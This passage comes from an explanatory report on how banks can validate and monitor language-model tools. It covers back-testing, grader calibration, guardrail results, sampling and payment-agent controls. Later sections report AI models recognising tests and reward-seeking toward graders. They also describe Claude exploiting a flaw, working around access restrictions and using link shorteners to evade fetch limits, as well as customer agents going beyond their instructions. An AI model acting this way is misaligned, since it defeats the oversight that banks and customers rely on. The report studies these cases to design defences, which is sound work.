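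| Reading the invoice | The correct supplier, number and amount for each test invoice | Run invoices with known contents |
| Supplier check | Pay only suppliers on the list | Submit an unlisted supplier and a name that differs by one letter |
| Payment limit | Reject anything above $50,000 | Submit $50,000.00 and $50,000.01 |
| Order match | Supplier and amount must match an open purchase order, if there is one | Rebuild the comparison and run both versions |
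| Permissions | The tool can file payments but can't edit the supplier list | Try to edit the list with the tool's login |

The supplier check, payment limit, order match and permissions are conventional software, and every test of them has one right answer. Validators should repeat these tests on the live system. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that a model can give different outputs in development and production even with the same prompt and settings. In the London Whale case, JPMorgan's reviewers approved a method without knowing what its spreadsheets did.

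Bhattacharyya and colleagues treat the prompt's wording as part of the model's specification, along with settings such as those that control the random choice of words. A validator can read the prompt but can't tell from it what the model will do. The model will usually follow a prompt that says "Never pay more than $50,000", but the limit is binding only if it is in the code. If the validator finds the limit only in the prompt, the tool should go back to its developers.

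The fixed rules can stop many of the model's mistakes from causing a loss. If the model reads $14,000 as $41,000, the payment is still under the limit, but the order match will stop it. In the inventory example, the tool made 20 serious errors a month, costing $60,000. If 80% of invoices have a purchase order and the errors are spread evenly across invoices, the order match could stop 16 of them and reduce the monthly loss to $12,000. The real benefit is probably smaller, because invoices without an order tend to be for irregular items such as repairs or legal fees, and those invoices may also be the hardest to read.

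A validator can also find a gap in the design by reading the rules, without running the model. The limit applies to each payment, and nothing limits the total for a day. If the model misread 100 invoices that had no purchase order, up to $5 million could be paid in error without any payment exceeding $50,000. The validator can ask for a daily limit.

Less of the credit-memo tool than of the payment tool can be turned into fixed rules. Code can check whether every figure in the memo appears in the accounts, but not whether the company's managers are as experienced as the memo claims. A bank that builds its payment tool around fixed rules will therefore find it easier to validate than the credit-memo tool, even though payments ranked higher in the inventory. Validators can also ask developers to move individual steps out of the model. For example, if the model calculates the ratio of a company's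 debt to its earnings, the developers can use a formula instead, which the validator can check with a calculator.

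## Comparing outputs with outcomes

A validator who can't explain how a model reaches its answers can still compare those answers with what happened. VaR is unusually easy to check this way because every trading day produces a new result.

### Back-testing a VaR model

Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on about 12.5 days. If returns are normally distributed and the reported VaR is half the correct figure, the threshold falls from 1.645 standard deviations to 0.82, and losses exceed it on 20.5% of days, or about 51 days a year.

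The bank can notice in less than a year. Suppose it investigates whenever it counts six or more such days out of 40, which is eight weeks of trading. It would investigate a correct model about 1.4% of the time and the halved one 86% of the time.

JPMorgan's published VaR was an average of losses rather than a cut-off. The OCC's lead examiner at the bank told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that it was the average loss on the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days, or the worst eighth. On the bell curve, the average of the worst eighth lies 1.647 standard deviations below the mean, almost exactly at the 95% cut-off, so the same back-test works.

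Counting the days when losses exceeded VaR doesn't measure how large those losses were. Risk.net's *JP Morgan logs two VAR breaches as trading revenue slumps* reports that the bank's regulatory VaR failed back-testing twice, with losses equal to 108% and 262% of the estimate. Two failures could be bad luck. But if the bank computed that VaR at the 99% level it used for capital in 2012, the larger loss was about six standard deviations. A normal distribution would produce a loss that large once in several million years.

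JPMorgan did little of this before it adopted the new VaR model in January 2012. The bank's Task Force found that the Model Review Group had done only limited back-testing, because the Chief Investment Office lacked the data for more. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and studied any differences, but this time the reviewers did not compare the two models' results. When Senate staff asked about testing, the bank replied that the question had "touched a nerve" and that it was "not proud" of the back-testing.

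A comparison would have been hard to explain away. For January 27, the old model gave the office a VaR of $132 million and the new one $66 million. Hagan told the Subcommittee that his model generally produced figures about 20% lower than the old one, and he was very surprised to learn of a 50% drop. By April 6 the two figures were $192 million and $68 million, a gap of almost two-thirds. (The Subcommittee elsewhere puts the gap at between 30% and 50% throughout, which doesn't fit those numbers.)

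Daily losses might have exposed the error more slowly than the arithmetic suggests, partly because the traders were understating their losses. The old model's figure had also probably been too high, so half of it was not necessarily half of the correct figure. The portfolio could also lose a lot of money without an exceptional loss on any one day. It lost money on each of the last nine trading days of January, and the total was more than $75 million, but the average was little more than $8 million a day. A back-test that only counts the days on which losses exceed VaR could miss a losing streak like that.

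### Why language models are harder to back-test

Some AI applications produce outcomes that a bank can observe. If the payment tool pays the wrong supplier, the supplier it should have paid will eventually complain. The outcome of a credit memo is whether the company repays. The bank takes years to learn this, and repayment also depends heavily on the analyst, the credit committee and the economy. A call summary usually has no later outcome that would show whether it was right.

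Someone therefore has to judge the output. If two bankers disagree on 10% of the summaries, an error rate of 3% may depend mostly on which banker marked them.

The model's answers vary between runs and with the wording of the question, so a validator who asks each test question once sees only one of the answers the bank's staff might get.

The test material may also have been in the model's training data. Public test questions and company filings are both on the web, so a model asked for a company's 2023 profit may be repeating a number from training. The validator can check this by changing the profit in the filing, say from $27 million to $31 million. If the model still answers $27 million, it didn't take the number from the filing. Using documents published after the model's training ended avoids the problem, at least until the vendor releases a newer version.

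### Test sets from real use

The closest substitute for back-testing is to collect a few hundred real inputs, ask experts what a good output would contain, and grade the model's outputs against their answers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who report no test results for their framework, want the sample to represent the full range of inputs the tool will receive. Loans are easy to sample this way because they come with fields such as region and product. Phone transcripts often have no such labels, so the researchers suggest using software to group the texts by meaning and then sampling from every group.

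Validators would mark a summary separately for completeness, misrepresented facts and fluency. If a tool looks up documents before it answers, they would also check whether it found the right documents and whether these support each statement. Separate marks help because the remedies differ. If a credit memo is wrong because the tool retrieved last year's accounts, the search needs to be improved, and a more capable model may make no difference.

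If experts mark 400 memos, each on a different company, and find serious errors in 12, the estimated error rate is 3%, and the true rate probably lies between about 1.5% and 5%. This average can hide a much higher error rate for some companies. Suppose 380 of the companies report in dollars and only four of their memos have serious errors, while the other 20 report in other currencies and eight of theirs do. The tool then fails on about 1% of the dollar reporters and 40% of the rest. Twenty memos are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough evidence for the bank to rule out using the tool on companies that report in other currencies.

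For *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a team at the data company Bloomberg assembled 10,400 inputs to financial question-answering systems and 7,340 outputs. At least three trained people labelled most of them as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was used. Labelling on this scale is expensive. A bank that copies this approach should record split votes as well as the majority label. If the labellers often disagree about what counts as an error, the bank should clarify the definition before collecting more data.

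### Repeating and rewording the question

Repeated sampling measures the variation between runs. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, treat each answer as a random draw. They run the same prompt many times, each time in a fresh session, group answers with the same meaning and count how often each meaning occurs.

One of their tests is a small credit decision. A borrower earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. The prompt includes the rule that debt payments between 30% and 50% of income mean medium risk. This borrower's payments are 40% of income, so the right answer is "medium".

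Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the question in five wordings. They ran it 100 times at each of three temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The share of answers that put the borrower at high risk depended strongly on the wording. Asking the model to review the ratio was not enough to fix the problem, and some rewordings made it worse.

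The results also depended on how the answers were marked. One wording asked for a classification followed by an explanation, and some answers to it opened with "High risk", worked through the ratio and ended with "Medium risk". Someone who read to the end would mark every answer to that wording correct, but software that read only the first line would record some borrowers as high risk. A validator should mark answers the way the live system will read them.

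Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model, and even the lowest temperature in the experiment, 0.8, is probably higher than a bank would choose for this task. The error rates shouldn't be applied to frontier models. But the experiment shows that a validator can't assume the results from one wording of a question will hold for other wordings, even when the question has a simple right answer.

Garcia-Lorite and Merino also asked the model to name the best music album ever, a question with no right answer, which makes it more like a request for a summary. At the lowest temperature, 90% of the answers were *The Dark Side of the Moon* and 10% were *Abbey Road*. When they told the model "I am American" first, the shares became 36% and 64%. They measure such shifts by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes:

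½ × (|0.90 − 0.36| + |0.10 − 0.64|) = 0.54

The measure runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 1, when the two sets of answers have nothing in common. A bank could use it to check whether adding an applicant's nationality changes the recommendations in its credit memos. It would have to group the memos by recommendation first, because almost every memo will be worded differently. In one version of the album test, 50 runs produced 27 different texts that all named the same album.

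The validator can vary the documents too. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest swapping in synonyms, adding spelling mistakes or reordering the documents a tool retrieves, none of which should change the meaning of the output. If a credit memo becomes more favourable when the auditor's report comes last, the bank has found a fault without having to agree on a perfect memo.

### Adversarial testing

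Testing a system on ordinary inputs won't show what happens when someone tries to make it fail. Gehrmann and colleagues collected their data at four events where people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance attacked systems that answered questions using news and company filings. Among other things, the participants tried to extract confidential information, obtain investment advice and override the systems' instructions.

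Of the 7,340 outputs, 772 (10.5%) were unsafe. The bank's staff would see a much lower rate in normal use, since most of them aren't trying to get unsafe outputs. A determined attacker might get them more often than the volunteers did. Adversarial testing mainly produces a list of faults to fix, and the percentage has little meaning outside the exercise.

Gehrmann and colleagues then used the data to test four guardrails, which are separate AI models that screen an application's inputs or outputs. They tested each with its standard instructions and again with instructions expanded to cover financial risks. They measured false alarms on 649 ordinary business questions written by experts.

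| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs caught, standard instructions | Unsafe inputs caught, expanded instructions | False alarms, expanded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 32.8% |

ShieldGemma caught the most, but it would block too many ordinary questions to be usable. If staff ask 10,000 questions a day and ten are unsafe, it would catch three or four unsafe questions and block about 3,280 ordinary ones. Only about one alarm in a thousand would be right. On the adversarial data, 79% of its alarms were right, because more than half of the inputs were unsafe. A bank that relied on the 79% would greatly overestimate how often the guardrail's alarms would be right in use.

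The comparison is a little unfair because Gehrmann and colleagues count off-topic questions and requests for investment advice as unsafe, and the developers hadn't designed the guardrails to catch most of these. But the guardrails also did poorly on the category that covers subjects such as violence and weapons, which they were designed to catch. F1 is a score out of 1 that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of unsafe inputs caught. Llama Guard 3 had a published F1 of 0.94 on its developer's test set but scored 0.34 on this category in the financial data. Definitions of the category vary somewhat, though Gehrmann and colleagues think this explains little of the drop.

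These guardrails are old, and newer ones are probably better, but the gap between the published scores and the results on financial questions is still a good reason for a bank to test a guardrail on its own data before relying on it.

### A second model as grader

Experts can mark 400 memos, but they can't mark every version of every memo under every wording. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore expect banks to use automated graders, including other language models. A grader can check whether the source contradicts each statement in the output. It can also write questions about the main facts, answer them independently and compare the answers with the original text.

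Another method regenerates the output several times and treats disagreement between the versions as a sign of fabrication. This works when the model is guessing, but it would miss a consistent error, such as always reading a loss written as "(2.1)" in the accounts as a profit.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider human checks on the grader essential, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the grader flags 6% of 10,000 summaries. Experts mark a sample and find that it flags 80% of the bad summaries and 3% of the good ones. If *p* is the true error rate, then

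0.80*p* + 0.03(1 − *p*) = 0.06

which gives *p* = 3.9%. The grader's own figure was half as high again as the true rate. If it wrongly flags 5% of the good summaries instead of 3%, the true error rate is only 1.3%.

A small mistake about the grader can therefore change the answer by a factor of three. Experts would have to mark about 1,100 good summaries to estimate that 3% to within one percentage point. The grader still saves most of the work on 10,000 summaries, but very little on 1,000.

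The calibration also applies only to the kind of output that the experts marked. If the bank switches to a model that makes fewer and subtler errors, the grader may no longer catch 80% of them. A grader from the same vendor as the model may be prone to the same errors and so miss them.

### Failures too rare for the test set

None of these methods is much help with a failure that happens once in 10,000 cases, because it is unlikely to appear in a few hundred tests. If a tool fails with probability *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about

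3 / *n*

In the album test, Garcia-Lorite and Merino told the model "I don't like The Dark Side of the Moon", and it never named that album in 50 runs at the lowest temperature. The statement seems to have worked, but by this bound the true rate of naming the album could still be as high as 6%. When they put the statement and the question in one message and ran it 300 times at the highest temperature, the album again never appeared, which lowers the bound to 1%.

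To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, a bank needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. For the payment tool, which handles 4,000 invoices a month, that is seven and a half months of invoices. If one test fails, the bound becomes about 4.7 / *n*, and the bank needs about 47,000 tests to support the same claim. If experts have to mark each output and spend five minutes on each, 30,000 tests would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

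Running the same tests again is cheaper than adding new ones, but it only measures how consistently the model handles those tests. If a validator runs 300 invoices 100 times each and all 30,000 results are correct, the model almost certainly reads those 300 invoices reliably. For invoices it hasn't seen, the validator still has only 300 independent tests, so the upper bound on the model's error rate remains 1%. Garcia-Lorite and Merino also point out that nobody outside the vendor can verify that separate runs of a closed model are statistically independent.

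The bound also holds only for inputs like the ones in the test. Imagine that 30,000 invoices pass, and then several suppliers switch to billing software with a new layout. If 2% of invoices now use that layout and the model misreads one in 20 of them, the failure rate from this cause alone is

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000, ten times the rate that the tests seemed to exclude. The arithmetic was correct, but it described last year's invoices. The same is true if the vendor changes the model, because the clean tests belong to the old version.

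Fraud is worse still, because the failure rate on ordinary invoices is no guide to how often a deliberate attack would succeed. Someone who hides an instruction to the model in an invoice has chosen that input because it may work. The supplier check and payment limit in the bank's own code protect against this better than any number of clean test results.

Conventional models have trouble with rare events too. To confirm by the same method that JPMorgan's losses exceed its comprehensive risk measure in only one year out of 100, the bank would need about 300 years without such a loss. Banks still use estimates like this and justify them with theory and data on smaller losses. No equivalent theory links a language model's common errors to its rare ones, so a bank has less basis for estimating how often the rare ones occur when it can't run enough tests.

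### When a model recognises a test

The arithmetic so far assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real work. This is always true of a VaR formula, but a language model processes everything in its input and may respond to signs that it is being tested. Test material often has recognisable features, such as invented company names, round amounts or unusually clean scans.

A model can recognize that it is being tested without revealing this in its output, as Anthropic found when it audited Claude Opus 4.6. A validator therefore can't rule out recognition by reading the answers, though that doesn't mean a bank's tool would behave worse in live use.

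Research on training gives one reason why behaviour might differ. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, published in July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research, a safety lab, and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader would reward.

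That run did not include safety training, so the effect could be weaker or absent in a model that a bank can buy. If a commercial model does have this tendency, a bank could overestimate its quality by testing it with prompts that reveal how it will be marked. For example, if the prompt shows that graders reward completeness, a memo tool might fill gaps in the accounts with plausible figures. The bank can easily leave the marking criteria and any mention of a test out of the prompt.

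A bank can also measure the difference. Suppose the payment tool misreads 6 of 3,000 test invoices, but staff find 24 misreadings in 3,000 live ones. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The validator then runs the same 3,000 live invoices through the test system. If the tool misreads about 24 again, the live invoices are harder than the test invoices. If it misreads only about six, the tool behaves differently in the two settings.

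Even then, the cause may be ordinary software. Garcia-Lorite and Merino gave their model the statement "I am nigerian" in three ways. When it came in a separate message before a question about albums, the answers varied. When it came in the same message as the question, or in an uploaded file, all 300 runs named a single album. A validator who pastes an invoice into the prompt is therefore testing a slightly different setup from a live system that attaches the invoice as a file. It makes sense to rule out such differences before concluding that the model has recognised the test.

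Test recognition is probably a minor concern for a tool that copies amounts from invoices, since the model would gain little by reading a test invoice more carefully. It matters more for an agent that can get around a restriction to finish its task, because graders may have rewarded exactly the good behaviour it shows in the test.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Much of this difficulty comes from open-ended output, which banks can avoid by choosing tasks such as extracting figures from company filings. Each figure has one right answer, so ordinary software can mark the output without an AI grader or a panel of experts. US-listed companies also tag the figures in their annual accounts in machine-readable form, which gives the bank a very large answer key at almost no cost.

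On such a task, a language model can be tested at least as well as many conventional models. The bank must wait two years to learn whether the car-loan score's predictions were right, but an extraction tool can produce thousands of results in an afternoon, before anyone relies on it. The validator can repeat the test with different wordings, edit some filings to check that the model is reading them, and look separately at banks, insurers and companies with unusual accounts.

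The large number of figures can still give a false sense of precision. If one odd layout causes several mistakes at once, a test on 30,000 figures from 300 filings is closer to 300 independent tests than to 30,000. The tags also contain occasional errors, so someone has to check the disagreements before counting them as model errors. But these are familiar statistical problems, and a validator who has back-tested a credit score will know how to handle them.

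The results don't cover what the bank does with the figures afterwards. A credit memo might contain 50 claims, 30 of them figures from the accounts. If the tool gets each figure right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, about 3% of such memos will contain at least one wrong figure. The other 20 claims have no answer key, so an analyst still has to judge them.

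## Use and monitoring after approval

An analyst who uses a model every day learns things about it that no validator could have found beforehand. Bank supervisors have tried to benefit from daily use in two ways, which people often confuse. Capital rules require a bank to run its business on its own risk estimates, so that it has a reason to get them right. SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, asked banks to treat users' experience with a model as evidence about it.

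### The use test

A large bank can calculate part of its required capital from its own estimates of how likely borrowers are to default. Lower estimates reduce the capital it must hold, so it has an incentive to set them too low. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, an international standard for bank supervisors, counters this incentive with a use test. The estimates must play an essential role in the bank's loan approvals, risk management, internal capital allocation and corporate governance. A bank that shows its supervisor one set of estimates but uses another for lending fails the test unless it can justify the differences.

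Suppose a bank has $1 billion of loans, 2% of them default each year, and it loses 40% of the money on each default. It should expect to lose $8 million a year. If it halves its estimate of the default rate, it needs less capital. But if it also uses that estimate to set interest rates, it charges borrowers enough to cover only $4 million of losses, and its lending staff will eventually have to explain a shortfall of $4 million a year.

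The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026), which gives guidance on the standard, describes the aim of the use test as "continuous pressure on the quality" of the estimates. Supervisors expect to see cases in which staff challenged the estimates. The committee still regards the test as a supplement to validation, not a replacement for it.

The reasoning holds only if users are worse off when the estimate is wrong. JPMorgan's VaR model fell outside these credit rules, but the London traders used it every day and gained from a low estimate. Their use therefore created pressure to lower the estimate, regardless of accuracy.

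Most generative AI tools don't feed into a capital calculation, so a bank has no comparable reason to keep a flattering version for its supervisor. Wide use also puts little pressure on accuracy. Most Citi employees with access to its AI tools use them regularly, which shows that they find the tools convenient. A service representative saves the same minute whether a call summary is good or bad, and the customer or the colleague who takes the next call has to deal with any mistake.

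The Basel standard also requires a bank to have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years before it can rely on the system for capital. Improvements to the system don't restart the three-year period. That is reasonable when an improvement adjusts a few weights. But replacing the language model inside an application can change every answer, so three years of good results with older models are much weaker evidence of how the next one will perform. The part of the use test worth keeping is its rule that a bank must validate the application its staff actually use, with the same prompt, documents and model version.

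### What users notice

The Federal Reserve and OCC expected users to notice when a model no longer reflected business reality. They also expected managers who disliked a result to question the model's assumptions, which would make developers defend their choices. But they warned that users concentrate on whatever affects their own results or pay, and may think a model is safe simply because decisions based on it have gone well.

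The guidance therefore told banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well. The need for this became clear a year later, when JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office disputed the risk model that made its portfolio look dangerous and accepted the one that made it look safe.

Errors in a language model's output are also harder for users to spot. A trader can compare today's VaR with yesterday's, but a credit memo has no previous value to check it against, and one that reports a $2.1 million loss as a profit reads just as well as a correct one. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about automation complacency, in which staff stop noticing the mistakes of a model that is usually right.

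Complacency among staff can even make a tool appear to be improving. If 5% of a tool's drafts contain an error and staff catch 80% of these, they correct 4% of drafts and 1% go out wrong. If, a few months later, the tool is no better but staff have grown used to it and catch only 40%, they correct 2% of drafts and 3% go out wrong. A manager who tracks corrections would see them fall by half and might conclude that the tool had improved, even though three times as many errors were reaching customers.

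A bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known mistakes in 50 drafts over a month, without telling the reviewers which ones. If they catch 40, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. A test of this size is precise enough to detect a fall to 40%, but not a fall to 70%. Someone has to remove any planted errors that the reviewers miss before the drafts leave the bank. The bank should also spread the planted errors out over the month, because staff who know they are being tested will read more carefully.

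### Monitoring a conventional model

Monitoring a credit score starts with its inputs, because these change long before anyone knows which borrowers will default. When the bank built its car-loan score, 20% of applicants fell in the low-score band, 50% in the middle and 30% in the high band. This quarter the shares are 35%, 45% and 20%. Lenders often measure such a shift with the population stability index:

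PSI = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

Here the three bands contribute 0.084, 0.005 and 0.041, for a total of 0.13. By convention, a value below 0.1 means little has changed, and one above 0.25 calls for urgent attention. At 0.13, someone should find out what has changed. Perhaps the bank has started taking applications from a dealer with riskier customers.

The score can still be right when the index is high, since it may predict the riskier applicants' defaults correctly. It can also be wrong when the index is low. If the price of petrol doubles, for example, the same kinds of applicants may default more often without any change in the inputs.

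The bank therefore also needs thresholds for errors. The Federal Reserve described them as "predetermined", which matters because a bank that sets a threshold after seeing the results can easily adjust it until the model passes. JPMorgan kept using its VaR model for weeks after staff found errors in its figures in April 2012. If the bank had agreed on a limit for such errors in January, it would have been harder to keep using the model.

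The bank's response to a breach depends on the kind of error. If the score ranks borrowers correctly but every group defaults 1.5 times as often as predicted, the bank can recalibrate it by multiplying every estimate by 1.5. If the supposedly safe group defaults more often than the supposedly risky one, the developers have to rebuild the score, because multiplying every estimate by the same number won't correct the ranking.

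### What changes with a language model

A credit scoring model stays the same until the bank changes it. An AI application can change because the vendor replaces or retires the underlying model, someone at the bank edits the prompt, or a document it searches goes out of date. Its users can also start asking about new subjects.

A small edit to a prompt can stop a tool from working for some customers, even though no one would call the result a new model. Suppose a manager adds "keep replies under 100 words" to the prompt of a tool that answers customers' e-mails. The replies get shorter, and some now leave out the deadline for disputing a charge.

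Banks can adapt the stability index to text by sorting messages into topics and comparing each topic's current share with its share during testing. But the formula divides by zero if a topic had no messages then. The bank should therefore keep a separate count of messages that fit none of the old topics, so that it catches changes such as a new payment-relief scheme that produces 6% of this week's messages.

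The bank has no equivalent of recalibration for a language model either, because a model that misreads losses has no multiplier to correct. The bank can narrow the tool's use. It can also rewrite the prompt, move a step into ordinary code or switch models, but each of these changes may break something that worked before.

### Fixed versions and repeated tests

In a workable routine, the bank first asks the vendor for a named version that will not change without notice, and records it in the inventory with the approved prompt. The Basel Committee already tells banks that use vendors' credit models to obtain documents explaining how a new release differs from the old one and how the vendor validated it. It also expects banks to review a vendor model's performance at least once a year. A yearly review is too slow for an AI tool whose model may change several times a year.

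Staying on a fixed version of a model postpones the work of changing it. If a vendor gives six months' notice that it will retire a model, and 300 of the bank's applications use that model, the bank has about 120 working days to test them all on a replacement. At two days per application, that takes five validators working on nothing else. The bank will probably have to test the highest-ranked applications properly and accept lighter checks on the rest.

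The bank should rerun its test set after every change, including its own edits to the prompt, and compare the results case by case. Suppose the old version made serious errors in 12 of 400 credit memos and the new one makes them in 10. The new version may have fixed nine of the old errors and introduced seven others. If all seven concern companies that report in foreign currencies, the bank has a new problem that can't be seen in the totals. Some differences will be random, so the validator should also run the old version twice and count how many results change.

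Vendors might also change something around a fixed model, such as a filter on its answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino propose their repeated-sampling method for continuous monitoring as well as for tests before release. It suits this problem because it needs only the model's answers. A bank could ask the model to rate the same borrower's risk 100 times every morning. If the model answered "medium" 90% of the time in a long initial run, the bank might investigate whenever the day's count of "medium" answers differs from 90 by ten or more. Chance alone would cause that about once in 500 days. If a hidden change cut the true share to 75%, the bank would have about a 90% chance of noticing on the first morning.

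This check detects changes but doesn't show whether they are improvements, and it covers only the questions the bank has chosen. The bank still needs people to review real output.

### Reviewing a sample

Consider a system that drafts and sends 10,000 replies to customers a day, of which 0.5%, or 50, are wrong. Staff review 200, picked at random. They should find one error on average, but the chance that they find none is

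0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

On more than one day in three, the reviewers will find no errors in their sample even though 50 customers received a wrong answer. After a clean sample of 200 replies, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%, which would be 150 wrong replies out of the day's 10,000.

The daily sample is better at detecting a sudden deterioration. Suppose the bank investigates whenever reviewers find four or more errors in a day:

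| True error rate | Wrong replies a day | Chance of a clean sample | Chance of an alarm | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 37% | 2% | 54 days |
| 1% | 100 | 13% | 14% | 7 days |
| 2% | 200 | 2% | 57% | 2 days |
| 4% | 400 | Almost none | 96% | 1 day |

If a prompt edit quadruples the error rate to 2%, the bank will usually know within two days. If the rate only doubles, the bank will take about a week to notice, and some 700 wrong replies will have gone out by then. A rise from 0.5% to 0.75% is hard to see from day to day, so the bank should also track a monthly total. Over 20 working days, the reviewers should find about 30 errors instead of 20. If the rate were still 0.5%, they would find 30 or more in only about 2% of such periods.

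These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 80%, they will report a clean sample on 45% of days, and the bank will underestimate the error rate by a fifth. The bank can correct for this by planting errors in the reviewers' sample and measuring how many they catch.

Staff can find more errors by reviewing the riskiest replies more often. Perhaps 1,000 of the 10,000 replies concern disputed charges, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. If staff take 150 of their 200 reviews from this group, they should find six errors a day instead of one. The other 50 reviews should cover the remaining replies, because the bank could be wrong about where the errors are. To estimate the overall error rate, the bank has to weight each group by its share of all replies, or the estimate will be far too high.

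Counting errors also treats them as equally serious. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest assigning a cost to each kind of answer, multiplying it by the answer's probability and adding up the results. If 49 of the day's wrong replies cost $20 each to correct and one wrongly promises a customer $5,000, the daily loss is $5,980, most of it from one reply. A random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including that reply. Software that flags every reply promising money would be much more likely to find it. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework likewise suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance.

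### Authority to suspend

Monitoring is of little use if nobody can act on it. The bank should decide in advance who may switch the tool off and at what threshold. That person should not need permission from the department that benefits from the tool. At JPMorgan, the people who had pushed for the new VaR model would have been unlikely to suspend it quickly.

The bank also needs a replacement for the tool if it suspends it. If a person takes six minutes to write a reply, 10,000 replies take 1,000 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 125 people. A bank that has moved those people to other jobs may be unable to suspend the tool even though it has the authority to. Going back to the last approved version is much easier, provided the vendor still offers it. This is a good reason to switch models well before the old one's retirement date, and to practise going back at least once.

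For less serious faults, the bank can suspend part of the tool. If the errors concern disputed charges, about 13 staff can write those 1,000 replies while the tool handles the rest.

### When the error is an action

The bank can have a person approve each of an agent's actions beforehand, or let the agent act while someone watches and can interrupt. Reviewing a sample afterwards is not enough, because the agent may already have sent the money.

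The payment tool files 4,000 invoices a month and makes 20 serious errors, costing $60,000. If a person spends two minutes comparing each payment with its invoice, approval takes 133 hours a month. An approver who catches 80% of the errors saves $48,000, or about $360 per hour of work. But only one payment in 200 is wrong, and someone who has clicked "approve" 199 times may not read the next one closely. If the catch rate falls to 10%, every payment will still be logged as approved by a human, but the saving drops to $45 an hour, which may not cover the approver's pay.

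Interruption takes less labour, but the person has to respond faster than the agent can do damage. If every payment goes wrong after a fault, the money at risk is

payments per minute × minutes to respond × average payment

An agent that files 10 payments a minute, averaging $15,000 each, could misdirect $2.25 million in the 15 minutes before someone stops it. Without a cap on the agent's speed, supervisors would mostly discover errors after the payments had been made. A workload of 4,000 payments a month averages only about 25 per working hour, so a cap of 30 an hour would hardly slow the work, and it would reduce the amount at risk in those 15 minutes to about $110,000.

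Approval and monitoring also catch different errors. An approver who looks at the invoice can see that the agent misread $14,000 as $41,000, but someone monitoring a stream of payments would see nothing odd about $41,000. The person monitoring is more likely to spot 12 payments to the same supplier in an hour, each of which looked fine to whoever approved it. It seems best to let ordinary code clear the payments that match a purchase order, have a person approve the remaining 20% or so, and monitor the total. Approval then takes about 27 hours a month, and the approver can check each payment more carefully.

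Agents can also look for ways around controls. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier. These cases came from tests and internal use, so they do not show how often a bank's agent would do such things.

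A monitor could miss actions that get around the rule it checks. A filter that checks web addresses against a list won't recognise a shortened one. Similarly, a payment agent with a limit of $50,000 could settle a $90,000 invoice in two payments of $45,000, and a monitor that checked each payment separately would flag neither. The bank should add up payments by invoice and supplier to catch split payments that together exceed the limit.

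An automatic monitor can also block an action before it takes effect. After the earlier incidents, Anthropic built one for its test environments that detects attempts to break out, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This checks actions beforehand, as approval does, at the lower labour cost of supervision, but the monitor can only stop the attempts it detects. Removing a permission is more reliable. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A bank whose payment agent doesn't need to browse the web should withhold web access from the start.

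### Agents that belong to customers

The agents that caused trouble at American banks in October 2026 were personal AI agents, not the banks' own. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks had detected them active inside customers' accounts. Customers had generally given the agents access and their login details, but some agents appeared to go beyond their instructions, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026).

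Most of the routine above fails here because the bank didn't choose the model, can't keep it on one version or rerun a test set when it changes, and has no entry for it in the inventory. The bank may not even know that an agent is involved, because the agent logs in as the customer. It also can't see what the customer asked for, so it can't tell whether the agent is following an instruction or making a mistake.

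The bank can still control what happens in the account. It can limit how quickly anyone adds new payees, delay the first large payment to each one, and ask the customer to confirm that payment through a separate channel. These checks work against theft as well as an agent's mistakes, so many banks will already have some of them. But confirmation will fail if the customer has also given the agent access to the phone or e-mail account that receives the request.

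## Who can independently review a vendor's AI model

A bank can test, limit and suspend its own AI applications without the vendor's help. Reviewing the underlying model is harder because the people who can examine it work for the vendor.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still want effective challenge to come from people with expertise, independence and the standing to get a model changed. They didn't list access as a separate requirement, and they hardly needed to for a model built inside the bank. JPMorgan's reviewers worked for the same company as Hagan and could have asked to see his spreadsheets, an option the buyer of a frontier model doesn't have.

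### Expertise, independence and standing

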